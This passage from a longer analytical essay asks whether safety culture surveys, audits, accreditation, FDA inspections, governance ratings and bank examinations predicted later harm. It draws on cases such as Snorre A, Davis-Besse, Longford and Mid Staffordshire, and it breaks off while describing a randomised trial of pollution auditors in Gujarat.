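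In the nuclear survey, staff injuries had the weakest relationship to safety culture of any measure. The correlation was zero in the same year and −0.25 the year after, just short of significance. Morrow and colleagues conclude that the injury rate is less relevant to safety culture than their other measures. They may well be right, since the questions were about nuclear safety, but another explanation is that injuries were rare. The average site had 0.10 accidents per 200,000 hours worked, or about one a year for every 1,000 full-time employees. Whether a site has none or two in a given year is mostly luck, which a survey can't predict.

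Minor and major accidents also have different causes. People cut their hands because of how they and their workmates do routine jobs, and they can describe those habits in a questionnaire. A pressure vessel bursts because of an unchecked design, unnoticed wear, or a decision made in an office years before. Most staff don't know about these things, so a researcher could get honest, well-informed answers about their working day and learn nothing about the vessel.

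Unplanned shutdowns and leaks occur often enough to study, and some of them could have turned into disasters. Better survey scores are modestly associated with fewer of these events, which is probably the best evidence that safety culture assessments have some predictive value. But a plant with few leaks and shutdowns can still be close to a disaster, so evidence that the assessments predict major accidents has to come from the accidents themselves.

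### Surveys taken before serious accidents

Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, asked whether a manager could tell from survey results when to worry. They picked three serious close calls on Norwegian offshore installations and checked the survey results from before each one to see whether the installation had scored below the industry average and whether its scores had been getting worse.

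Only one of the three installations was below average a year before its close call. Since roughly half of all installations are below average in any year, you would expect one or two out of three by chance. Kvalheim and colleagues doubted that such slight trends would have prompted a manager to act. They reasonably called the results inconclusive, since three cases can't show that the surveys are worthless. Still, a manager who relied on the surveys would have had no clear warning in at least two of the three cases. The Norwegian government's *Risk, development and follow-up* says that the historical data used to monitor the country's offshore risk can show how things have developed so far, but not how they will develop.

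The best-documented Norwegian case is the platform Snorre A, or Snorre Alpha. On 28 November 2004 gas blew out of a damaged well there, with some 200 workers on board. Nobody was hurt. The Petroleum Safety Authority, Norway's offshore regulator, called it one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf and found "serious failings and inadequacies" in how the operator, Statoil, had planned and carried out the drilling, as TerraDaily (2005) reported. Björn Lindberg of the Norwegian Petroleum Museum writes that only chance and favourable circumstances prevented a major accident with deaths. Statoil's own analysis found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes, according to Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005). (Equinor is Statoil's present name.)

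Researchers surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, before the blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout and found that they gave nearly opposite pictures. Antonsen concluded that such surveys have little predictive value.

Part of the mismatch may have come from changes on the platform. Statoil took over Snorre A in 2003, the year of the survey. According to World Oil (2008), it accepted the platform without asking for an independent review of its technical condition, and it cut costs by combining the platform's operations with those of eight others nearby. Under the deal, Statoil also had to pay any operating costs above the previous operator's level. These terms would have been very useful for judging the risk on Snorre A, but few of the crew who filled in the survey are likely to have seen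 them, and the effects may not have reached the platform by the time they answered.

A Dutch case avoids the problem of a long delay between assessment and accident. In September 2013 a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force completed a safety culture assessment, and in October one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, compared the assessment with the account of the accident. They had designed the assessment so that flattering answers would be harder to give than in a questionnaire that asks people to agree or disagree. For each of 28 topics, respondents chose among five descriptions of a workplace, listed in random order, without knowing which one the designers considered most mature. Of the squadron's 76 aircrew, 31 replied.

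The aircrew described a squadron that was open, learned from its mistakes and balanced the mission against safety. The accident investigators reported that the co-pilot had noticed the light post but not mentioned it, that the crew had deviated from the standard radio calls, and that a similar accident had happened three years earlier. On most of the topics the researchers could compare, the assessment was more favourable than the investigation. The main exception was how free crews felt to make their own decisions. The assessment suggested that crews would seldom refuse a risky task, but this crew refused the parking spot they were offered because they thought it was too small. They then carried on without the marshaller who was supposed to guide them.

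The paper's title is too strong. One accident can't establish that good scores predict accidents, because a well-run squadron will have one occasionally. The researchers also compared 31 people's opinions of their squadron with a report on one crew on one day, and they already knew about the accident when they matched the investigators' findings to their own topics. The case does show that an assessment made only weeks before the accident, and more careful than most, contained no sign of the behaviour that investigators later blamed.

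Hindsight can also mislead investigators. Norwegian rules have mentioned health, safety and environment (HSE) culture since 2001, and Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik's *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) argues that investigators who blame a "poor HSE culture" may stop looking for the real causes too early. So when a survey and an investigation disagree, the survey may have described the culture more accurately, though Antonsen prefers the investigation as more thorough. For prediction it makes little difference which was right, because a survey that accurately described a healthy culture would still have given no warning of a blowout.

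Aircrew and platform workers also tend to view themselves favorably. In the nuclear survey, statements about respondents' own responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7, far above the other themes, and were the least useful for prediction.

### What assessors had concluded about Davis-Besse and Longford

Regulators and company auditors can inspect equipment and read records, as bank examiners read loan files, so their assessments ought to predict accidents better than questionnaires do.

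In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. Cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid, and the boric acid in it had eaten into the steel. The reactor stayed shut for two years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a campaigning group that often criticises the industry, the NRC estimated that no US reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

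The NRC had introduced a new system for rating plants two years before the discovery at Davis-Besse. It combines inspection findings with performance figures and places each plant in one of five columns, from routine oversight to unacceptable performance. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, and had therefore carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. According to the NRC, its task force found that the agency's assessment of the plant had not considered all the available information. The task force also blamed the plant for neglecting safety issues, and both the industry and the NRC for failing to learn from other plants.

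The industry body INPO also assesses US plants, but its ratings are confidential, according to the *Davis-Besse* page on the trade site NukeWorker. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether INPO's assessors were more worried than the regulator.

The NRC did have a warning about Davis-Besse that didn't depend on any opinion of the plant's management. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, every other US plant of the same type had already found cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. NRC staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001 so that the plant could inspect its tubes. FirstEnergy objected that the plant could run safely until its planned refuelling in the spring, and the NRC shelved the order and let it run until mid-February. The NRC's engineers were right about the tubes, but the order concerned the cracks, and nobody seems to have suspected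 how far the corrosion had gone.

Davis-Besse is poor evidence against process ratings specifically, because the NRC based its ratings largely on results, which also looked fine. It is better evidence against relying on a general impression of an operator. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers Davis-Besse an example of the rating system at its worst and the Palo Verde plant in Arizona an example of it at its best. At Palo Verde, the NRC flagged a decline early in its ratings and kept flagging it until the owner reversed it. A fair assessment of the system's record would need to cover all the plants, including those flagged for no good reason.

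A year after the discovery, consultants at Performance, Safety, and Health Associates completed their *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) as part of the plan to restart the reactor. The evaluation may have helped the plant improve, but it can't count as a prediction. Neither can the many accident reports that list a weak safety culture among the causes. Morrow and colleagues cite five of them from 2007 to 2012, including the inquiries into Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Fukushima. None of these inquiries looked at comparable sites with an equally weak culture and no accident.

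Esso's own assessors had reported favourably on the Longford gas plant before the explosion there on 25 September 1998. The explosion killed two people and seriously injured eight, and the loss of gas affected 1.4 million households, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*. A pump had stopped, part of the plant became dangerously cold, and the people on duty did not understand what would happen when they tried to restart the pump. The Royal Commission concluded that Esso had not given its employees the knowledge to deal with this. Hopkins lists deficient auditing among the causes.

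The auditors missed some obvious gaps. According to Clarke's (2000) summary of the findings for a mining safety conference, Esso had never carried out a hazard and operability study of the gas plant that exploded. In this standard exercise, engineers work through a plant and ask what would happen if the temperature, pressure or flow at each point were wrong. The operators also had no current operating procedures for the hazard. Even an auditor who only reads documents could find both gaps. Power's argument that auditors check the system and not the work therefore explains only part of the failure, since these auditors also missed gaps in the system.

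The rest of the commission's criticism is closer to Power's argument. The commission found that the management system had become an end in itself. Staff had reported problems in the plant in June and August 1998, including an episode of abnormal cold, and Esso either ignored the reports or studied them for their possible effect on production.

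## Certificates, accreditation and inspection grades as predictors of harm

Workplace injuries, hospital deaths and faulty products are much more common than blowouts and reactor accidents, so researchers can compare assessments with outcomes at thousands of firms instead of reasoning backwards from one disaster. However, findings about these ordinary harms may be of little use in judging the risk of a major accident.

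### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing health and safety at work before ISO 45001. To get a certificate, a firm had to show an auditor that it ran a system for managing hazards. The standard didn't require any particular injury rate, so a firm with a bad injury record could pass.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched ten certifiers' confidential records of just over 1,300 certified US workplaces with injury figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected from individual workplaces between 1995 and 2016. The injury figures come from a survey sent to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, which private employers must answer by law. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from a company that sells safety management certificates, describes an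 earlier version of the study.

Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because safer workplaces are more likely to apply for certification, which researchers call selection, or because certification makes workplaces safer, which is improvement.

| Injuries a year per 100 employees | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that get a certificate | 4.0 | 2.9 |
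| Similar workplaces that do not | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The gap between 4.0 and 5.0 is due to selection, since no workplace had a certificate yet. Injuries then fell by 10% at the workplaces that stayed uncertified, so the rate at those that got certificates would probably have fallen from 4.0 to 3.6 anyway. It fell to 2.9, an improvement of about 20% over 3.6.

Viswanathan and colleagues found both effects in the real data. US workplaces that later got a certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. In the earlier version of the study, each extra case of injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of certification in the next two years, and each extra case of a more serious kind with 36% lower odds. After certification, workplaces had 20% fewer cases than their matched controls, and 24% fewer cases that forced an employee to change jobs or restrict their duties. The earlier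 version's estimate for the most severe injuries was too imprecise to be very informative.

A buyer choosing between two suppliers wants the safer one, whether certification made it safer or it was already safer when it applied, so both effects count. A government considering compulsory certificates should count only the improvement from certification, because safer firms will no longer be more likely to apply once every firm has to.

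A buyer who can already see each supplier's past injuries also learns less from the certificate. If one certified and one uncertified workplace from the invented example each had 100 employees, and luck were the only other influence on their injuries, the certified one would have fewer injuries in the following year about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. If the two had started with the same record and differed only by the 20% improvement, the figure would be about 61%, so the certificate would add some information, but not a lot.

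The 20% figure may also overstate the certificate's effect. A new manager who cares about safety might both apply for a certificate and replace old machinery, and the new machinery would have reduced injuries anyway. Employers also report the injury figures themselves, and those with a certificate to protect have a reason to leave out borderline cases. A buyer gets a safer supplier whether the certificate or the manager reduced injuries, but under-reporting would make the supplier look safer than it is.

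A missing certificate is almost useless for judging a workplace's safety. The survey data cover more than two million workplaces, and the ten certifiers had certified about 1,300. Nearly all safe workplaces are therefore uncertified, so certification doesn't help rank them.

Evidence from Spain suggests the opposite about selection. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a national survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Interviewers asked managers about accidents in the previous two years.

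| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant, and it favours the uncertified firms. It deserves little weight because the averages count every firm equally, whatever its size. A single death at a certified firm with ten employees could add about 0.05 to the certified average, and about eleven deaths at firms that small would account for the whole difference.

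Certificates were also more common in industries with more accidents. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous trades face more scrutiny and apply for certificates partly to look respectable. This need not conflict with the American result, which came from comparing similar workplaces, while the Spanish comparison was largely between industries. A building firm that is safer than other building firms can still be more dangerous than a bank. Some of the Spanish accidents may also have happened before the firm was certified, so the survey can't really test whether certificates predict later accidents.

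Smaller studies have mixed results. The Spanish paper cites a study of 149 Spanish firms in which certification lowered accident rates, and exploratory studies of a few companies in Colombia and Iran that found no benefit. It also cites a matched comparison of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, by Levine and Toffel, in which injury rates declined slightly at firms that adopted ISO 9001. That standard covers quality management and contains little about safety, so the decline might reflect better-organised work in general.

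### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, must be accredited by a private body or inspected by a state agency. About three-quarters pay for accreditation, mostly from the Joint Commission. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection, using about 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six operations.

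| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical patients who died within 30 days | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Surgical patients who died within 30 days | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Medical patients readmitted within 30 days | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Surgical patients readmitted within 30 days | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their stay, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The figures for deaths and readmissions are adjusted for patients' age and illnesses and for hospitals' size, type and region. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, though their results offer slight evidence that it was. Medical deaths were 0.4 percentage points lower in accredited hospitals, which is one fewer death for every 250 medical patients if the gap is real. The P value was 0.03, which would usually count as significant, but they were testing four main outcomes and had set a stricter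 threshold of 0.0125. The difference in medical readmissions was also small, but it easily met that threshold.

The study compares two kinds of inspection. State agencies inspect hospitals every year and the Joint Commission visits every 18 to 36 months, so hospitals without accreditation are still inspected. The study therefore can't show whether inspection makes hospitals safer, but it does suggest that patients learn very little from a hospital's accreditation.

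The two groups are also very different. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and 28% had an intensive care unit, compared with 34% and 73% of Joint Commission-accredited hospitals. Better-resourced hospitals probably seek accreditation, which should have made it look more useful than it is. Some hospitals may also have been inspected after the deaths in question, because the inspection records ran from 2014 to 2017. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for hospitals accredited in 2014, using deaths and readmissions in 2015, so that accreditation came before the outcomes. Accredited and state-inspected hospitals again had similar results.

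Pellegrini (2019), writing for the American College of Surgeons, argued that accreditation won't improve every aspect of quality, so researchers should look at the outcomes it is designed to improve. He counted 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and 4 had negative findings.

A count of favourable articles does not measure the size of the benefit. Lam and colleagues also note that much of the earlier research on hospital accreditation measured processes of care, many of which the Joint Commission emphasises and assesses. Finding that accredited hospitals do well on those is close to predicting an examiner's next rating from the last one. But Pellegrini has a point about fit, because inspectors who spend much of their time on staffing, equipment and procedures across a whole hospital may learn little about whether a pneumonia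 patient will survive the month.

A 2021 literature review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported better outcomes, five found no effect, and none found harm overall. The favourable results on deaths came from only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish one. In some of these studies, patients were less likely to die at hospitals that complied more fully with the standards.

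A hospital's degree of compliance with the standards is more informative than a simple pass. When most hospitals hold the same certificate, it can't distinguish between them, but how far each fell short of the standards still could. Similarly, a composite rating of 2 gave bank supervisors little information because most banks had one.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter even less. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a rival accreditor that visits every year and requires ISO 9001 certification. The two groups differed significantly on one of 24 measures, the death rate from heart failure, which was 11.1% at Joint Commission hospitals and 11.7% at DNV hospitals. With 24 tests, one such result is about what chance would produce. Lam and colleagues had found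 small advantages for Joint Commission hospitals in pneumonia, gastrointestinal bleeding and kidney failure. Kayfes's pneumonia figures also favor Joint Commission hospitals, but the difference is not significant.

### Mid Staffordshire

In England, a hospital trust is the public body that runs one or more hospitals. Trusts could apply to become foundation trusts, which had more freedom from central government, and the regulator Monitor decided whether they were fit for it. Monitor approved the Mid Staffordshire trust on 1 February 2008. By March 2009 it had found the trust in significant breach of the terms of its approval, partly for poor governance, according to Monitor's *The Case for Appointing a Trust Special Administrator*.

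The change of mind followed an investigation by a different regulator, the Healthcare Commission, which began a month after the approval because of the trust's death rate. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported that the death rate had been high since April 2003. Monitor knew this but had concluded that the rate was not a sign of poor care or poor governance. The Commission found serious understaffing, a lack of training and many management failures. It also concluded that the trust seemed to have lost sight of its priorities in its drive for foundation status, and had cut already low staffing to save money.

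Monitor's assessors probably missed problems that already existed when they approved the trust. Governance could instead have collapsed in the thirteen months after approval, but that is much less likely, because the death rate had already been high for nearly five years and the trust had cut staff as part of its effort to win approval. Monitor seems to have doubted its own methods, since it asked KPMG to find out where it could improve its assessment process.

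This case counts against the view that process ratings give the earlier warning. The death rate was the warning, and the people assessing governance discounted it. Their caution had some basis, because hospitals that take sicker patients do have more deaths, but an assessor who is offered that explanation can check it by visiting the wards. A fuller judgement of Monitor's assessments would need the later records of the other trusts it approved and of those it turned down.

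The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) reports that 103 patients and relatives got in touch after the Commission announced its investigation, and 99 of them were critical. People with complaints are the most likely to respond to such an announcement, so the proportion means little. The responses also came too late to count as a prediction.

### Risk scores and inspectors' ratings in England

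After the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which had replaced the Healthcare Commission, began sending large teams of specialists into every trust. It rated each trust as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. To help decide which trusts to inspect first, it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, which scored each trust on about 150 equally weighted indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and whistle-blowers' reports.

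Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the ratings from the first 103 inspections, which began on average 77 days after the score came out. The scores had almost no predictive value, with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Inspectors gave one of the two lower ratings to 78% of the trusts in the three high-risk bands and to 81% of those in the three low-risk bands. The CQC would have been right 48% of the time if it had predicted poor care only at trusts in the high-risk bands, and about 80% of the time if it had predicted poor care at every trust.

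The scores were slightly better at identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors gave an inadequate rating to 22% of trusts in the highest band and 9% of the rest, but only 6 of the 13 inadequate trusts were in that band.

Here the numbers were supposed to predict the inspectors' ratings, the reverse of the comparison researchers made with banks. Griffiths and colleagues offer several explanations. The tool may have been too crude, with bad indicators obscuring good ones. Figures for a whole trust may hide one dangerous ward. The inspectors' ratings may be unreliable, or the two methods may measure different things.

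The ratings add a lot of information if the inspectors saw poor care that the figures missed, but very little if the inspectors were inconsistent. Finding out would require following the trusts afterwards to see whether patients did worse where the inspectors had been harsh and the figures were good, which the study did not do. Evidence from banks suggests that such disagreements can be informative, since Agarwal and colleagues found that the part of a rating the accounts could not explain predicted which banks would deteriorate.

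The CQC later replaced the tool. According to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, it looked for the indicators and combinations of indicators most strongly related to its own quality ratings. That is a reasonable way to plan inspections, but it has the same flaw as the FDIC's old pricing formula, because a tool fitted to inspectors' ratings will reproduce their mistakes.

Patients' opinions may be more useful than the 150 indicators were. *Wisdom of patients* (2017) combined patient feedback into a single score and concluded that the score could identify a high-risk group of organisations for inspection. The score is available almost immediately and in finer detail than most existing data. Like platform crews, patients see the work from the inside, but they have less reason to flatter the organisation.

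### Factory inspections and recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants that make medical devices, normally every two years. Its investigators check whether the plant's procedures and records meet the rules, and grade the inspection by how serious any problems are.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, analyzed 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. Their statistical model estimated how much an inspection result raised or lowered a plant's later risk of a recall, allowing for plants with several recalls. Inspection results reliably predicted recalls, but became unreliable as the investigator gained experience of the site.

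In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball said the results of an investigator's first inspection of a plant were "highly predictive of future recall risks", and the results of later inspections much less so. Recalls also became more likely as the same investigator kept returning, whatever grade the plant got. Ball thinks the investigators may become complacent. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports a 57% increase in recall risk after an investigator's third audit of a firm.

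That last figure is based on limited data. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits by an investigator to a plant, 1,285 second visits, and only 285 third or later visits, or 6% of inspections.

The rising risk might come from how the FDA assigns investigators rather than from complacency. The FDA might keep sending an investigator back to a plant because it is worried about the plant, and such plants would have more recalls in any case. This doesn't explain as easily why the grades stopped distinguishing between plants. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) estimates that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but that forecast holds only if familiarity is the cause.

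Recalls are a better test than the number of violations found, which earlier research on repeat visits counted. Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering that recalls are hard to manipulate, whereas fewer violations might mean either a better plant or a less attentive investigator. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, since a conscientious manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. This would tend to hide a link between good inspections and few recalls, but the researchers found one anyway.

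Agarwal and colleagues limited their sample to banks whose examiners changed regularly, and found that examiners' discretion improved prediction. If familiarity dulls bank examiners as it seems to dull FDA investigators, discretion may improve prediction less at banks with the same examiner every year.

### Governance ratings compiled from outside

Commercial rating firms score the governance of listed companies, largely from public documents, and sell the scores to investors. They are not regulators and have no right to inspect the companies. In *Rating the Ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker tested whether the scores were useful.

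IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008) describes a study of the corporate governance ratings that four firms issued in 2005. The researchers followed the rated companies through 2007, tracking share returns, shareholder lawsuits and restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. The raters had made what the researchers called "bold claims" about predicting such outcomes. The researchers found almost no link between the ratings and share returns. The few correlations that did appear were very small and "did not appear to be useful", said Larcker, one of the researchers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*.

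One of the four, RiskMetrics, also advised investors how to vote at shareholder meetings. Its governance ratings had little or no relation to that advice, so its own analysts don't seem to have relied on them much. In *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, Gwynne reported that Gow's message to the raters' clients was "Don't pay for this stuff".

The ratings came before the outcomes, which is not true of much of the evidence on safety culture. But two years is a short horizon, and shareholders often sue after a fall in the share price whatever caused it, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. That would still be weaker than the strong relationship the rating firms had advertised.

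Rossi's proposed risk score for banks would include some things outsiders can see, such as the qualifications of directors on the risk committee. The record of the commercial ratings is a reason to doubt that part of the score. The score would also include criticisms from examiners, who have been inside the bank.

### Which assessments predicted harm

| Assessment | Did assessors visit? | Harm | Result |
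|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 certificate, US | Yes | Injuries | 20% fewer after certification, from a lower starting point |
| Private accreditation of US hospitals | Yes, but the other hospitals had inspectors too | Deaths within 30 days | A small difference at most |
| Degree of compliance with accreditation standards | Yes | Deaths in hospital | Fewer at more compliant hospitals in some studies |
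| FDA inspection, investigator's first visit | Yes | Recalls | Good prediction |
| FDA inspection, later visits | Yes | Recalls | Much weaker prediction |
| Commercial governance ratings | No | Restatements, lawsuits, share returns | Little or none |

Every assessment here that predicted harm included a site visit, while the ratings compiled at a distance predicted almost nothing. But a visit is not enough, since Esso's assessors had been to Longford, and FDA investigators who knew a plant well judged it less accurately than those who were new to it.

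The assessments that predicted harm also looked directly at how firms prevent it. Safety-system auditors examine how a firm prevents injuries, and FDA investigators examine how a plant prevents faulty devices. The make-up of a board is many more steps removed from a shareholder lawsuit. Hospital accreditation is somewhere in between, which may be why its results are so mixed.

Grades also helped prediction, because they separate firms that would all receive the same pass. The OHSAS certificate had some predictive power even though it has no grades. This was partly because few American workplaces had one, and those that applied were already safer. Buyers would therefore learn less from the certificate if every supplier had it.

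These patterns come from a few studies in different industries. The comparison between ratings made with and without a visit is especially loose because the harms differ too. The English hospital data allow the most direct comparison, since the same trusts had both a score calculated remotely and a rating from a visit. The two did not match, and nobody has yet shown which better predicted later deaths.

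## How acting on a rating, and paying for it, changes what it shows

Following those English hospitals for longer might still not show which method was better, because a regulator that rates a hospital inadequate will press it to improve, and if it does, the rating will look too harsh. Most comparisons of ratings with failures have this problem, since regulators issue ratings to act on them. An auditor may also go easy on the firm that pays for the audit, and a firm that faces the same audit every year learns how to pass it.

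### When the regulator acts on the warning

The hypothetical inspector flagged about 130 of 10,000 firms, including 30 of the 40 that would fail if nobody acted on her list. The table shows how her record changes when someone acts on it.

| After she flags 130 firms | Firms that fail | Of these, firms she flagged | Share of failures she caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 40 | 30 | 75% | 23% |
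| 15 of the 30 failing firms on her list fix their problems | 25 | 15 | 60% | 12% |
| All 30 fix their problems | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| The regulator closes 10 sound firms on her list | 50 | 40 | 80% | 31% |

Her judgement is equally good in every row. If all 30 firms fix their problems, acting on her list has prevented three-quarters of the failures, but a researcher who checked the list against the remaining failures would get an AUC of about 0.49 and conclude that she was guessing. If the regulator closes ten sound firms on her list, she looks better than she is, because ten of her false alarms now count as failures.

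Bank supervisors can make a bank more or less likely to fail. Kandrac and Schlusche (2020), cited by Correia and colleagues, found that supervision made banks take less risk and lowered their chance of failing. But Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision made banks more likely to fail in the 2008 crisis.

The study covers about 3,600 banks and relies on the chance timing of their examinations. Smaller state-chartered banks in good condition usually alternate between federal and state examiners, and federal examiners tend to give the same bank a worse rating. If a bank's last examination before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 was by state examiners, it was due for a federal one within the next 18 months, whatever its condition. Banks due for a federal examination were similar to the rest in size, profits, capital and earlier ratings.

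From late 2008 to 2013, banks that drew federal examiners had ratings 0.22 of a grade worse on average, and their chance of failing was 3.2 percentage points higher. The average failure rate in the sample was 3.4%, so if half the banks had drawn federal examiners, about 5.0% of that half would have failed, compared with 1.8% of the other half. The effect on failure was 4.3 points for banks in areas where house prices had fallen most and 2.1 points for the rest.

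A poor rating early in the crisis brought more and longer examinations. Examiners made these banks admit more loan losses, which lowered their reported capital, and supervisors' power to take drastic action depends largely on reported capital. Two banks with the same loans could therefore get different ratings, and one could fail while the other survived, because they were examined at different times. A researcher who pooled such banks would find that the worse rating had predicted the failure.

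Most of the banks that supervisors closed between 2008 and 2023 were probably insolvent. Only 2% of the 542 failures cost the insurance fund nothing, and if supervisors had often closed sound banks, the fund should have been able to sell more of them without a loss. Lenient examiners seem to have let some insolvent banks stay open, and any that later recovered or found a buyer count as survivors in the data.

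Strictness also appears to have saved money. The fund lost an average of 22 cents per dollar of assets on the failed banks in the experiment, and about 9 cents less on those with stricter examiners, which closed about 432 days sooner. Only 116 banks in the experiment failed, so both estimates are imprecise, and the saving is significant only at the 10% level. But lending was also 5.8% lower at banks with stricter examiners than at the others by the end of 2013, although the gap had disappeared by 2018. Correia and colleagues say they can't judge whether supervisors close too many banks or too few.

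Supervisors usually choose the closure date as well. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed from 2000 onwards, all but 28 closed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. The average rating before failure was 4.9 for the Friday closures and 4.4 for the others. Between 1865 and 1935, when owners or depositors usually forced a bank to close, failures were spread evenly across the week.

Closures of this kind probably make the composite rating look more accurate than it is in the last year before failure. Banks that heed a warning and recover make it look less accurate than it is at longer horizons. These recoveries may explain some of the fall in the rating's AUC as the horizon lengthens, but probably not all of it, because forecasts based on banks' accounts also get worse.

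Supervision affects those accounts too. Banks with stricter examiners paid out less in dividends, a difference of 1.4% of their pre-crisis assets, which should have left them with more capital than other banks. But they reported slightly less capital, because examiners had made them recognize losses that other banks left out. Anyone forecasting from the accounts would therefore have judged them riskier than similar banks with lenient examiners and hidden losses.

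### How banks respond to an unexpected grade

Ratings also change banks that are not close to failure. Beyhaghi and colleagues forecast 22,754 of the 25,245 ratings in their study of bank holding companies and measured how far the examiner's rating departed from each forecast. Six measures explained 72.5% of the variation in ratings: the company's previous rating, its size, its profits, and its equity, loans and securities relative to its assets. For publicly traded companies, adding 28 more measures, including share prices, raised the proportion explained only from 68% to 71%.

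An outsider could not make the same forecast, because it depends heavily on the previous rating, which is confidential. If two companies had the same accounts but one had been rated a grade worse last time, the forecast for that company would be about 0.7 of a grade worse this time. Public data alone must explain less than the 70% to 80% that Beyhaghi and colleagues report.

Examiners departed from the forecast by 0.22 of a grade on average. The departures were about 15% smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the company, and about 12% smaller when the examiner did not visit. Not visiting made little difference at publicly traded companies, about which investors and analysts already publish a lot. It made more difference at privately held companies, as you would expect if examiners learn things on a visit that nobody else reports.

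Ratings also depended on the examiner's temperament. An examiner who had been a full grade harsher than the forecast at other companies was about a quarter of a grade harsher at the next one. The Federal Reserve did not assign harsh examiners to companies with worse previous ratings, so its assignments don't seem to explain the difference.

Companies responded to unexpectedly harsh ratings by cutting back. A year after a rating one grade worse than forecast, a company's assets were 5.9% smaller, its loans had fallen by 2.1 percentage points as a share of assets, and its equity had risen by 0.3 points. Adjusting for each examiner's usual harshness barely changed these results. Ratings more lenient than forecast had little effect on size or capital, but more loans went bad afterwards.

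Harsh grades, by contrast, were not followed by more bad loans than usual. The companies that received them had cut their lending in the meantime, which may be why. The harsh examiners may also have been wrong, and the figures do not separate the two explanations. A researcher who judged examiners by bad loans alone would count the lenient ratings as missed warnings and the harsh ones as false alarms, even if the harsh ones had prevented losses.

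These companies did not get their grades at random, either. An examiner who found a serious problem may have given a harsh grade to a company that was about to shrink anyway. The crisis experiment is more convincing on this point because which banks got strict examiners depended on the calendar, and those banks lent less too.

### Auditors who depend on the firm for their fee

A firm that hires its own auditor can switch to another after a poor rating, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

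Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three visits a year and reports to the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking all the readings at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

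The trial covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

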